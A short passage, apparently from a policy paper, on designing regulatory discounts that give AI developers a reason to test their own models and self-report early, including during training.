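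Developers would also need a reason to test their own models. At the break-even discount, a developer that never tests expects to pay the same as one that tests and reports, so even a modest testing cost would lead it not to test. The regulator could require internal tests at fixed points, or make the discount slightly larger. It should offer the discount only for reports that arrive before official testing begins. A developer that reports during training and stops training should get a larger discount, since its model has been exposed for less time and may not yet have reached its full ability.
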